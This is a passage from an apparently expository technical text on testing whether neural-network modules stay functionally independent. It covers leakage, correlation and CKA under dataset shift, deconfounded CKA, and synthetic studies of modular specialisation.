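| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
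| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

Without leakage, the correlation between the modules' outputs equals r, the correlation between the attributes. If elongation and redness are unrelated in training but elongated objects tend to be red in the new data, the output correlation might rise from 0 to 0.6, although each module still responds only to its own attribute. With a leakage of 0.5 and unrelated attributes, the output correlation is 0.45, all of it due to leakage.

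When e is 0.5 and r is −0.5, the two effects cancel, which hides the leakage. A researcher who trained the modules on such pictures would find them uncorrelated, but would then measure a correlation of 0.45 on new pictures whose attributes are unrelated. The leakage is the same in both sets, so the rise does not mean that the modules have become less independent.

The correlation of the outputs therefore can't separate r from e. A value of 0.45 could come from correlated inputs and no leakage, from leakage and unrelated inputs, or from many combinations of the two. To separate them, the researcher can compare pictures that are all equally red. Among these pictures x₂ only adds a constant to B, so if the outputs still vary together, elongation must be affecting B. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly Gaussian, the variance of x₁ among equally red pictures is 1 − r², and the covariance of the outputs is

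cov(A, B | x₂) = e(1 − r²).

The same expression holds for other distributions if "holding x₂ fixed" means subtracting from each output its best linear prediction from x₂. The covariance of A with x₂ is r and that of B with x₂ is 1 + re, so the covariance between the remainders is (r + e) − r(1 + re) = e(1 − r²).

This covariance is zero if there is no leakage, whatever the value of r. In the case where the effects cancelled, it is 0.38. Dividing it by 1 − r² gives e, the amount by which B changes when x₁ rises by one unit. The correlation with x₂ held fixed would be less useful. In this model it is 1 for any positive leakage, because only x₁ still varies.

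The check fails if r is exactly 1 or −1, because every picture with a given redness then has the same elongation and there is nothing to compare. When r is close to 1 or −1, the check works but needs far more data. If B also contains some random noise, the uncertainty in the estimate of e is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), so the check needs about 50 times as many pictures at r = 0.99 as at r = 0 to reach the same precision.

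### Leakage that starts outside the training range

In the model so far, the leakage is the same for every picture. Suppose instead that

B = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − 3),

and that no training picture has an elongation above 3. The second term is what a very common type of artificial neuron computes: nothing below a threshold, and a steadily growing output above it. On every training picture B equals x₂ exactly, so holding x₂ fixed reveals no leakage, and neither would any other test on those pictures. A colour module with this hidden term and one without it produce identical outputs throughout training.

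They differ on more elongated objects. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 leaves B unchanged, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases B by 1. If elongation in the new pictures is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1, and is unrelated to redness, the correlation between the modules is 0.43. If the mean is 5 instead, the correlation is 0.70.

The modules really do lose functional independence here, even though their weights are frozen. Changing the attribute that A handles affects B over the new range, although it had no effect over the training range. Anyone who used B's output as a measure of colour alone would get wrong answers on the new data.

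To detect the problem, the researcher has to vary x₁ beyond 3 and observe B's output. Disabling module A would not reveal it, because B gets elongation from the picture, not from A.

### Six explanations of a measured rise

Researchers sometimes add a training penalty on correlation between modules. This penalty can create leakage if it outweighs the module's own training target. In the first model, the correlation is zero when e = −r, so if r is 0.6 in training, the penalty is smallest at e = −0.6. Module B then outputs x₂ − 0.6x₁, the part of redness that elongation does not predict. The modules are uncorrelated on the training data, but on new data their correlation is −0.51 if r falls to 0 and 0.57 if r rises to 0.9.

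A penalty on linear correlation can also leave nonlinear dependence in place. Suppose elongation, x₁, is Gaussian and unrelated to redness, x₂, and B = x₂ + 0.5x₁². When the mean of x₁ is 0, the modules are uncorrelated because very round and very elongated objects raise B equally. If the new objects are more elongated and the mean rises to 1, the correlation is 0.63.

Shared components produce a rise in another way. Suppose that both modules came from one pretrained model and inherited a response c to the texture of the background, so that A = x₁ + c and B = x₂ + c. If c has variance v and is unrelated to shape and colour, then

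corr(A, B) = (r + v) / (1 + v).

With plain backgrounds in training, v might be 0.04, which gives a correlation of about 0.04 when r = 0. Busier backgrounds that raise v to 1 would raise the correlation to 0.50, even though elongation still has no effect on B and redness has none on A. Holding x₂ fixed gives a false alarm here, because the background alone gives the outputs a covariance of v. The researcher can avoid this by relating B to the true elongation x₁ instead of A's output, or by holding both attributes fixed. If the shared component also responds to elongation, then elongation affects B through it. That effect is leakage, so the two explanations overlap.

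A small sample can also make unrelated modules look similar, as the CKA scores for random data showed. The table lists a check for each explanation.

| Explanation of the rise | Check that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The inputs are more correlated | Select new pictures so that r is the same as in training. The rise disappears. |
| Training masked the leakage | Hold x₂ fixed in the training pictures. B already varies with x₁. |
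| Leakage starts outside the training range | Plot B against x₁ with x₂ held fixed. The line is flat inside the range and slopes outside it. |
| An independence penalty worked only on the training data | Retrain without the penalty and compare e. Also measure the correlation on unseen pictures from the training source, in case the penalty fitted only the pictures it was computed on. |
| Both modules rely on a shared component | Hold x₁ and x₂ fixed. The outputs still vary together until the researcher replaces the component in one module. |
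| There are too few samples | Draw equally small samples from the training data, and shuffle the pairs in each set. The small training samples give the same high score, and the new score is no higher than its own shuffled baseline. |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, with a leakage of 0.5, raising r from 0 to 0.6 increases the correlation between the modules from 0.45 to 0.81. Selecting a subset of the pictures in which r = 0 brings the correlation back to 0.45, and the fixed-x₂ check shows that the remaining correlation comes from leakage. Selection does not work if the new pictures contain values that the training set lacks, because then no subset of them resembles the training data.

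Every check except the last also requires the researcher to know x₁ and x₂. This is easy with coloured shapes, but nobody has a complete list of the attributes that modules might respond to in photographs or ordinary text, so researchers have to work from the raw inputs.

### Frozen networks whose similarity depends on the test images

The first effect in the table can be extreme in real networks. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examines representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method closely related to CKA. RSA measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two systems' representations, then correlates the two sets of distances.

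The analysis starts with two fixed mathematical functions. One measures the similarity of two inputs by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them. In an invented set of points standing for birds and bicycles, points that were farther apart also tended to have larger angles between them, and the representations produced by the two functions were highly correlated. In a second set, standing for dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle were not related in this way, and the correlation was low even though the functions had not changed.

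Dujmović and colleagues then trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one copy on the ordinary photographs and others on versions in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the category. The copies trained with the pixel classified perfectly when it was present and at about chance level when it was absent, so they had learned to use the pixel and little else. For one of these copies, the pixels were placed so that categories represented as similar by the network trained on ordinary photographs had pixels close together.

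This copy had a low RSA score with the ordinary network on photographs without the pixel, but on photographs with the pixel the score was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Copies whose pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's arrangement of categories scored much lower on photographs with the pixel. A similar experiment comparing networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques gave the same pattern.

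The experimenters chose the pixel positions to produce this result, so it proves that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs. In a further study, they argue that the natural grouping of categories in standard image sets makes such coincidences plausible.

The choice of test inputs can matter even when the new inputs are only rotated versions of the old ones. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) analyses four neurons that encode a direction on a circle and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or not at all if that cosine is negative. The test inputs are the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If these match the preferred directions, each input activates one neuron, and the dot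 product of the responses to neighbouring inputs is 0. If the preferred directions are shifted by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and the dot product is 0.5. A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly in both cases.

For one module of each type, these dot products give a linear CKA of 0.82 on the four test inputs. Rotating all four inputs by 22.5 degrees gives both modules the same matrix of dot products, which raises their CKA to 1. Neither module has changed, and a task that treats all directions alike is no easier or harder than before. The effect disappears if the test inputs cover the circle densely and evenly, because rotation leaves such a set unchanged. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also show that ordinary training can make the preferred directions drift, so comparisons between two moments in training may reflect this drift.

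### Deconfounded CKA

Cui and colleagues correct for similarity between two networks that comes from their inputs. It matters most in the early layers, where two similar photographs tend to produce similar activations even if the weights are random. They subtract this similarity before computing CKA.

The researcher first builds a matrix K⁰ that holds the similarity of every pair of raw inputs, in the same way that K holds the similarity of every pair of activation vectors. The next step is to find the multiple of K⁰ that fits K best,

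α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²,

and subtract it, which leaves dK = K − αK⁰. The other module's matrix L gets the same treatment with its own α. The remainders are usually no longer valid similarity matrices, because some of their eigenvalues are negative. Cui and colleagues remove those eigenvalues and apply the ordinary CKA formula to the rest.

Applied to the two-module model, the method works surprisingly well. Let K⁰ measure the similarity of pictures by elongation and redness, with equal weight.

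| Leakage e | Input correlation r | Ordinary CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

Without leakage K⁰ is K + L, and α is ½ for both modules. The remainders are ½(K − L) and ½(L − K). Each is the other with its sign reversed, so the parts that survive the removal of negative eigenvalues have nothing in common, and the score is 0 for any r between −1 and 1. With leakage the score stays above zero even where ordinary CKA misses it. (These values omit a final rescaling of the matrices. It normally has no effect on CKA, but its factor is exactly zero in a case as symmetrical as this one.)

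The result depends on a K⁰ built from exactly the two attributes that matter. A K⁰ built from pixels also reflects the object's size and position and the background, and may barely reflect shape. The deconfounded score also varies between 0.11 and 0.20 while the leakage stays at 0.5, so a small change in the score does not prove that the leakage has changed.

Cui and colleagues first tested real networks using ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They scrambled two copies with random noise and compared their first layers on 20 CIFAR-10 images, which gave an ordinary CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have been far more similar than the scrambled pair. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72.

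In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether each measure could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the third and fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified none. Neither measure identified any in the later blocks. They suggest that the deeper layers of these pairs really were different, because the networks had learned different categories.

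Two of their experiments involve a change in the data. In the first, which their preprint describes in detail, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a pretrained image network on photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings, and copies of a pretrained language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Fine-tuning should alter the representation less when the new domain resembles the original data more. They estimated this resemblance from how poorly a separate classifier distinguished the two domains, and computed its rank correlation with the similarity of the network before and after fine-tuning. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.90 for images and from −0.36 to 0.92 for text, where ordinary CKA had put the languages in roughly the wrong order. The improvement for text is large, but each experiment used four domains.

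Deconfounding CKA improved predictions of accuracy on unfamiliar data by much less. Cui and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-18 from different random starts and measured their accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. They tested whether copies whose activations resembled those of the most accurate copy also had similar accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.139 for ordinary CKA and 0.145 for the deconfounded version. All the activations came from uncorrupted images, as in the tests by Ding and colleagues, where the relation was also weak. The improvement was largest, at 15 per cent, for the corruption that alters contrast, which had made the images much more alike. It was smallest, at 1 per cent, for zoom blur.

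The method assumes that the inputs' similarity simply adds to the representation's similarity. Cui and colleagues found that more complicated formulas fitted little better, but they accept the assumption may fail in deeper layers, where the correction helped less. Subtracting the similarity of the previous layer instead of that of the raw inputs improved the results for deep layers, but it also discarded everything the earlier layers had contributed.

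Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, a later version of the pixel study. They warn that regressing out confounds may not prevent false conclusions when the inputs are complex and the confounds unknown. For example, their altered pixel is such a small part of the image that a K⁰ built from all the pixels would barely reflect its position, so most of the false similarity would probably remain after the subtraction. Deconfounded CKA is best suited to removing similarities that are obvious in the raw input, and it can leave in place those that only a trained network picks out.

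### How far similarity carries over between datasets

A similarity score depends on both the inputs and the modules, so it would help to know how much scores change between datasets when nothing is wrong. The available studies compare whole networks rather than modules inside one network, but their networks also have frozen weights.

In the 2024 workshop paper *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues measured the similarity of models on out-of-distribution data and on small parts of the training data, such as a single class. The similarity of two models changed in both cases, but relative comparisons, such as whether model A is closer to B than to C, changed little as long as the datasets were reasonable. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports that CKA and Procrustes distance scores also shifted significantly on data from another distribution, but that the scores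 on familiar and unfamiliar data were correlated.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested this on a much larger scale, with 64 image models and 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures and medical scans. The researchers computed linear CKA for every pair of models on every dataset. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. The absolute scores did not carry over reliably between datasets, but the relative scores partly did, with an average correlation of 0.756 and a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. Squaring the average correlation suggests that model pairs' scores on one dataset account for a little over half of the variation in their scores on another.

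Consistency was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between models trained on labelled categories and models trained on images and captions. Results on two medical datasets and one aircraft dataset agreed poorly with results on almost all the others. Similarity varied most from dataset to dataset for model pairs with middling similarity, and varied little for pairs with very high or very low similarity.

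A change in CKA between modules on new data is therefore unremarkable in itself. A researcher with several modules can compute the change for every pair and look for pairs that rise more than the others. If the score for shape and colour goes from 0.1 to 0.3 while all the other pairs rise by about 0.2, the new data are the more likely cause, although a shared component could also raise every pair at once. If only one pair rises, that rise needs a separate explanation. If modules behave like the models in this study, a large rise from a score near zero is more unusual than an equal rise from the middle of the scale.

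The choice of reference data also matters when a comparison method must first be fitted. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) learns transformations that bring many models into a common space, then scores each image by how similarly the models represent it. The pattern of agreement among these scores was nearly the same for ImageNet and THINGS, two broad image collections, with a correlation of about 0.99. But when the researchers scored animal images using transformations fitted only on animals, the scores were uncorrelated with those from transformations fitted on everything except animals.

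*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much of a change comes from the inputs. The researchers fitted linear maps from a language model's activations to brain recordings of people listening to speech, and the maps lost accuracy when applied to a different dataset. To test whether the change of speech was responsible, the researchers repeated the transfer with principal components computed from the model's activations without any brain data. Across 184 combinations of model, layer and datasets, the two losses had a correlation of 0.58, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Differences in recording method or data processing may account for some of the remaining variation. Many of the 184 points share the same recordings, so they are not independent evidence.

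## Synthetic experiments in which the correct division of labour is known

Nobody can list every attribute that modules might respond to in photographs or ordinary text, but researchers can use synthetic data instead. If they write the rule that produces each input and its correct output, they know which sub-tasks exist, which module should do each one, and how strongly the sub-tasks are related. They can then check a measure of specialisation against the correct division of labour, or change one property of the data, retrain the network and measure the effect.

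### Modules and rules in equal numbers

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from a fixed number of rules, R. In the simplest version, an example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names the rule. The correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. If rule 1 has weights 2 and 1, and rule 2 has weights 1 and 2, the input (3, 5) should give 11 under rule 1 and 13 under rule 2. All rules are equally common, and a modular network has exactly as many modules as there are rules, so in the ideal solution each module handles one rule.

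Two harder versions of the task suit other kinds of module. For attention modules, which let each token use information from other tokens, a token's rule determines which two tokens to look up, what to retrieve from them and how to combine it. For recurrent modules, the rule at each step determines how to update a hidden state. In every version, some networks had to predict y itself (regression) and others only its sign (classification).

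The four types of model differ in how much of the division of labour the designers supply.

| Model | How it works | What training still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network receives x and c | Everything |
| Modular | Each module receives x and c, and produces an output and a confidence score that sets its weight | What to base the division on, which module takes which rule, and the rules |
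| Modular-op | Modules as before, but their weights depend on c alone | Which module takes which rule, and the rules |
| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The module that belongs to rule c has weight 1, the others 0 | The rules |

In the three modular types, the final output is the weighted sum of all the modules' outputs. If p(m) is the average weight of module m, the Collapse-Worst metric is

C = 1 − R · min p(m),

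which is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if at least one does nothing. A companion metric, Collapse-Avg, covers underuse across all the modules, with a normalising factor of R/(R − 1).

Three further metrics measure specialisation, and all of them are 0 in the ideal case. Inverse mutual information is

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R,

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between the module and the rule. Alignment starts from a matrix A that holds the weight of every module under every rule. It is the distance from A to the nearest matrix that assigns each rule to a module of its own. Adaptation tests what happens when the rules are no longer equally common. Mittal and colleagues drew many sets of rule frequencies at random, sorted the rules and the modules from least to most used, and averaged

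Σ |frequency of the i-th rule − usage of the i-th module|.

Suppose there are four modules and four equally common rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 never runs. Collapse-Worst is then 1. The mutual information between module and rule is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the inverse mutual information is 0.25. If the rules instead occur 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time, and module 4 handles the last two, the modules' usage is 10, 20, 0 and 70 per cent, and the Adaptation sum is 0.6. If every module has a weight of ¼ under every rule, Collapse-Worst falls to 0 but the inverse mutual information rises to 1, so equal use of the modules is not evidence that they specialise.

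Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, using 2 to 32 rules and five network sizes. The GT-Modular networks performed best most of the time, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better. Specialisation therefore helped, but training rarely produced it. The Modular and Modular-op networks both suffered from collapse and poor specialisation, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Modular-op did only slightly better than Modular, so specifying what the division should be based on was not enough.

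To test the networks out of distribution, the researchers increased the variance of the inputs and, for the sequence tasks, changed the length. GT-Modular networks again did best overall. Ordinary modular networks usually beat monolithic ones by a small margin, but the results varied widely. In regression on unfamiliar inputs, they did better than monolithic networks in every comparison when the modules were simple feed-forward networks, but in only about 6 per cent when the modules were recurrent.

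These shifts were mild. The rules and their labels stayed the same, no test required a new combination of rules, and performance out of distribution often tracked performance on familiar data. The results show that a correct division of labour helps on somewhat larger or longer inputs, but they do not show that modules stay independent under all shifts.

The collapse and specialisation metrics also measure only routing, meaning the weights that the modules receive, and not the modules' activations. Suppose that a GT-Modular network uses the two rules from the example above, with one module computing 2x₁ + x₂ for any input and the other computing x₁ + 2x₂. Every metric is 0, the ideal score. But if both modules run on the same inputs, and x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with equal variance, the modules' outputs have a correlation of 0.80. On new data in which x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5,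 it rises to 0.93. Routing is perfect in both cases, so the metrics cannot show whether the correlation between activations has changed.

### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

The two-digit networks that Béna and Goodman used to study wiring have two recurrent modules and no router. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network must report the first digit; otherwise, it must report the second. For example, the answer is 4 for 4 and 8, but 8 for 3 and 8. To balance the task, they also trained the networks to give the other digit as a second answer. The modules have to cooperate only a little, because each can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

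The structural score Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p) follows from counting connections. Each of the two modules has n neurons and all n² internal connections, and a fraction p of the n² possible connections runs in each direction between the modules. A fraction 1/(1 + p) of all connections therefore lies inside the modules. Q is this fraction minus one half, the fraction expected inside the modules if the same number of connections were placed at random. With 25 neurons per module, there are 625 possible connections each way, and a network that keeps about 62 of them has a Q of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.5. The network looks very modular by this score, even though each module can still send a one-bit message to the other over any of about 62 connections.

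Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. Each begins with a number for the strength of the link between module m and digit k, rescaled so that 0 is the chance or baseline level and 1 is a perfect link. Call the rescaled number M(m, k). The specialisation of one module, and of the whole network, is then

F(m) = M(m, 1) − M(m, 2)

F = |F(1) − F(2)| / 2.

For the probing measure, the researchers freeze the trained network and train a separate classifier to predict digit k from the output of module m alone. If the classifier's accuracy is 91 per cent for the module's own digit and 55 per cent for the other digit, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, because guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. If both modules give these values, F is 0.4.

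For the ablation measure, the researchers use a single classifier that takes both modules' activations as input. They then mask one module's activations and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses on each digit.

For the correlation measure, they take pairs of inputs, x and x′, that share digit k, and average the Pearson correlation between the two activation vectors that module m produces:

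E[ corr(h_m(x), h_m(x′)) | digit k is the same in x and x′ ].

The baseline is the average correlation over all pairs of inputs. A fully specialised first module responds to (4, 8) much as it does to (4, 3), so its correlation is high for pairs that share the first digit and no higher than the baseline for pairs that share only the second.

Unlike the correlations in earlier sections, which compare two modules on one input, this compares one module with itself on two inputs. It directly tests for leakage, that is, whether a change in the second digit alters the first module's response. Both vectors come from the same module, so their neurons already match, which is why Béna and Goodman saw no need for CKA.

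All three measures rose late and sharply as the wiring became sparser. Such different methods would be unlikely to agree if none of them captured anything real. However, they disagree about where specialisation begins. Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the work, used modules of 100 neurons and found that two of the three measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49. The third, which counted how many of the weights needed for a digit lay in each module, rose from the start, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

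The earlier version also shows that probes can mislead. When the researchers retrained the full connection from a module's neurons to its output, the module could identify digits very well even if its recurrent weights were random and untrained. The activations held so much information about the image that the new output layer could identify the digits on its own. The researchers solved this by forcing the information through a layer of five neurons. Without such a restriction, a successful probe shows that a module contains the information, but not that the module has processed it.

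The modules specialised most when the connections between them were sparsest, but accuracy on the whole task then fell to about 60 per cent. A network that recognised both digits perfectly but guessed which one to report would score 55 per cent, since the two digits are the same in a tenth of cases. The most specialised modules could therefore barely coordinate, at least at this size.

### Resources, inputs and time

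When each module saw only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of cross-connections. When both modules saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on module size. The modules divided the work once a single module was too small to recognise both digits. A narrow layer before the output also increased specialisation.

The design of the output had a less obvious effect. In some networks each module had its own output layer, and the more confident module determined the answer. One module then often determined every answer while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a form of specialisation too, but it scores low on their measures, which detect only a division by digit. Researchers who know the intended division of labour can test for it, but a network can still divide the work in other ways.

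Specialisation also depended on how separable the inputs were. Modules that received letters from two different sets specialised more than modules that both received digits.

Strongly correlated digits kept the modules from specialising, but part of that effect may come from the measure. Suppose the two digits match half of the time and are otherwise unrelated, and the first module ignores the second digit. A probe can still predict that the second digit equals the first, and will be right 55 per cent of the time. If the researchers train and test the probe on such pairs, the module's specialisation score can't exceed 0.5, even though there is no leakage. The measure therefore confuses correlated inputs with leakage, as in the two-module model. Testing every network on unrelated digits would remove this problem.

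Because the modules are recurrent, Béna and Goodman could also measure specialisation at each time step. With a constant input and many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, which gave the modules new information at every step, specialisation kept falling.

In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules specialised in it, including the one meant to handle the other digit. When the second digit appeared, each module first returned to its own digit, and then specialisation declined again. This happened faster in networks with 100 cross-connections than in those with one.

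The weights stayed fixed throughout, but the same module was specialised on its own digit at one time step and on the other module's digit at another, depending on the input the network was receiving. In the version published in January 2025, Béna and Goodman conclude that a static notion of specialisation is probably too simple for more complex systems. When comparing two datasets, both measurements therefore have to come from the same time step, or a difference in timing could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

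### Why one shared layer couples two sub-tasks

Experiments like these show that modules often fail to specialise, but not why. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) explained why for linear networks, whose learning they could describe exactly. They studied systematic generalisation, the ability to deal with new combinations of familiar parts.

The data describe eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives the three features and an index, a set of inputs of which exactly one is on for each object. It must produce some outputs, such as whether to turn left or right, that depend on a single feature, and others that are unique to each object.

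A network can get the feature outputs right either by using the features, which also works for objects it has never seen, or by memorising the answer for each index, which doesn't. Both fit the training data equally well.

A network that used only the features would need very little data. The eight objects form four pairs of opposites, such as the large red square and the small blue circle, and any three objects from different pairs are enough to determine the rule. Of the 56 possible sets of three, 32 (57 per cent) meet this condition, and 91 per cent of sets of four determine the rule. To learn the unique outputs as well, the network has to see all eight objects. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as finding a simpler part of a problem, such as this rule, and learning it separately from the rest.

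To see whether ordinary training does this, they solved the equations for gradient descent in a network with one hidden layer and small initial weights. The network's overall function is a sum of modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. The strength of a mode after time t is

π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) · exp(−2λt/τ)].

Here λ measures how strongly the input pattern and the output pattern vary together in the data, δ is the variance of the input pattern, π₀ is the initial strength and τ sets the time scale. Each mode grows along an S-shaped curve towards λ/δ, and modes with a larger λ grow first.

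For these data there are three distinct strengths of mode, and only the strongest contributes to the feature outputs. It also draws on the index, and it contributes to the unique outputs. The network therefore can't learn the general rule without also learning some of the memorised one. Their equations imply that the share of the feature output that comes through the index is

k·r² / (2ⁿ + k·r²),

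where n is the number of features, k the number of copies of the index and r the strength of its signal. With three features and one index of strength 1, the share is one ninth. If the index signal is three times as strong, it is just over half.

Dividing the hidden layer into modules helps only if the division is exact. Jarvis and colleagues first gave the feature outputs and the unique outputs separate hidden layers but fed all the inputs to both layers, and the index still affected the feature outputs. They got a systematic solution only when they also separated the inputs, so that the module for features never received the index. When even some of the unique outputs shared a module with the feature outputs, the network behaved like the undivided one again.

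They describe how this could happen with photographs. If most red things in the training images are cars, a module meant to detect red will also learn features of cars, and when the task is to find a red ball, it will look for something car-like.

A test of the idea in a nonlinear network used images of three handwritten digits side by side, forming a number from 0 to 999. The network had to identify each digit and classify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. In an undivided convolutional network, a common design for images, the error on the digits could not reach its minimum until the error on the whole numbers had become low. A second network had two parallel streams, each with half as many filters, one for the digits and one for the whole number. Over ten runs, the digit output of the divided network was the only output with an error close to zero on new images. The three-digit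 images contain nothing equivalent to the index, which may be why dividing the outputs was enough.

The mathematical result uses a strict definition of failure, which counts any influence from the index. A network that gets one ninth of its answer from the index might still classify an unseen object correctly, but with a weaker output. The proof shows that leakage is unavoidable in these undivided networks, but the harm depends on how strong the index is.

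### Range and statistical independence

Jarvis and colleagues argue that, in an undivided network, any correlation between two parts of the data couples what the network learns about them. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, reach a different conclusion for networks that must save energy. They ask when single neurons specialise, so here each neuron counts as a module. The sources are the underlying variables, such as elongation and redness.

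In their basic model, a linear network encodes the sources s as activations z and must be able to reconstruct s perfectly. Activations can't be negative, just as a biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Among all the networks that satisfy these conditions, they look for the one that minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the data, W_in and W_out are the weights into and out of the neurons, and λ sets how much weights cost relative to activity.

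Because activations cannot be negative, the range of the data matters. If the sources have a mean of zero, a neuron needs a bias, a constant added to its activation, just large enough to keep the activation from falling below zero. Its average energy is its variance plus the square of the bias. For a neuron that responds to one source, the bias depends on the lowest value of that source. A neuron that responds to the sum of two sources needs a large bias if both can be at their lowest together, and a smaller one if they never are.

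Suppose elongation and redness are each either 1 or −1 in a set of ten pictures. Both are 1 in four pictures, both are −1 in another four, and the last two are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the correlation between elongation and redness is 0.6. In a second set of twenty pictures, sixteen are average in both respects, (0, 0), and the other four are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the correlation is 0.

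Two neurons can encode either set separately, as s₁ and s₂, or mixed, as (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The mixed code is a rotation of the separate one, so the total variance and the penalty on the weights are the same, and only the biases differ.

| Pictures | Correlation | Mutual information | Energy of biases, separate | Energy of biases, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners present | 0.6 | 0.28 bits | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
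| No corners present | 0 | 0.016 bits | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 |

The separate code is more efficient for the first set, even though its sources are clearly dependent, and the mixed code is more efficient for the second, even though its sources are almost independent. In the second set, no object is extreme in both respects at once, so a neuron that adds the two sources never receives low values from both together.

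This compares only two possible codes, but Dorrell and colleagues proved a condition that covers all of them. For two sources with a mean of zero, each oriented so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest, the best code is fully separate if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. With both weights equal to 1, the first set of pictures gives 4 + 1.2 on the left and 2 on the right, and it also passes for all other weights. The second set gives 1 and 2, so it fails. The constant λ does not appear, so the answer is the same however much weights cost.

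The proof holds only for linear networks, but the pattern also appeared in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When every combination was possible, the neurons in the hidden layer separated the two variables. When Dorrell and colleagues removed combinations at the corners of the range, the neurons increasingly mixed the two. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not have this effect. Correlating the variables while keeping the full range caused less mixing than removing corner combinations did at the same mutual information.

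Recurrent networks and networks trained on realistic images showed a similar pattern. But without the limits on energy and negative activations, the network in the pixel experiment did not separate the variables even when they were independent.

Dorrell and colleagues also avoided the problem that probes have with correlated data by measuring how much information a neuron's activation gives about one source when all the other sources are known. A neuron that responds only to elongation therefore scores zero for redness, however strongly the two are correlated in the data.

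This correction works only for sources that the researcher knows about. In another experiment, the researchers trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron encoded one object. When the researchers analysed the same neurons as if they knew of only two objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

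Their finding seems to conflict with that of Béna and Goodman, whose modules stopped specialising when the digits were strongly correlated. The networks differ in too many ways to compare directly, and the earlier result may partly reflect how specialisation was measured. The conflict with Jarvis and colleagues is smaller than it seems. In their data the index determines all three features, so most combinations of index and features never occur, and both theories would predict mixing.

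The range of the training data also affects later measurements. Suppose a network has learned the mixed code from the second set of pictures. Its two neurons are uncorrelated in training because elongation and redness vary equally. If redness varies twice as widely in the new pictures and is still unrelated to elongation, the correlation between the neurons becomes −0.6. With the separate code, it would have stayed at 0. A low correlation on the training data therefore doesn't show that two neurons have separate jobs, and changing the scale of one property can reveal that they don't.

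### From small networks to large models

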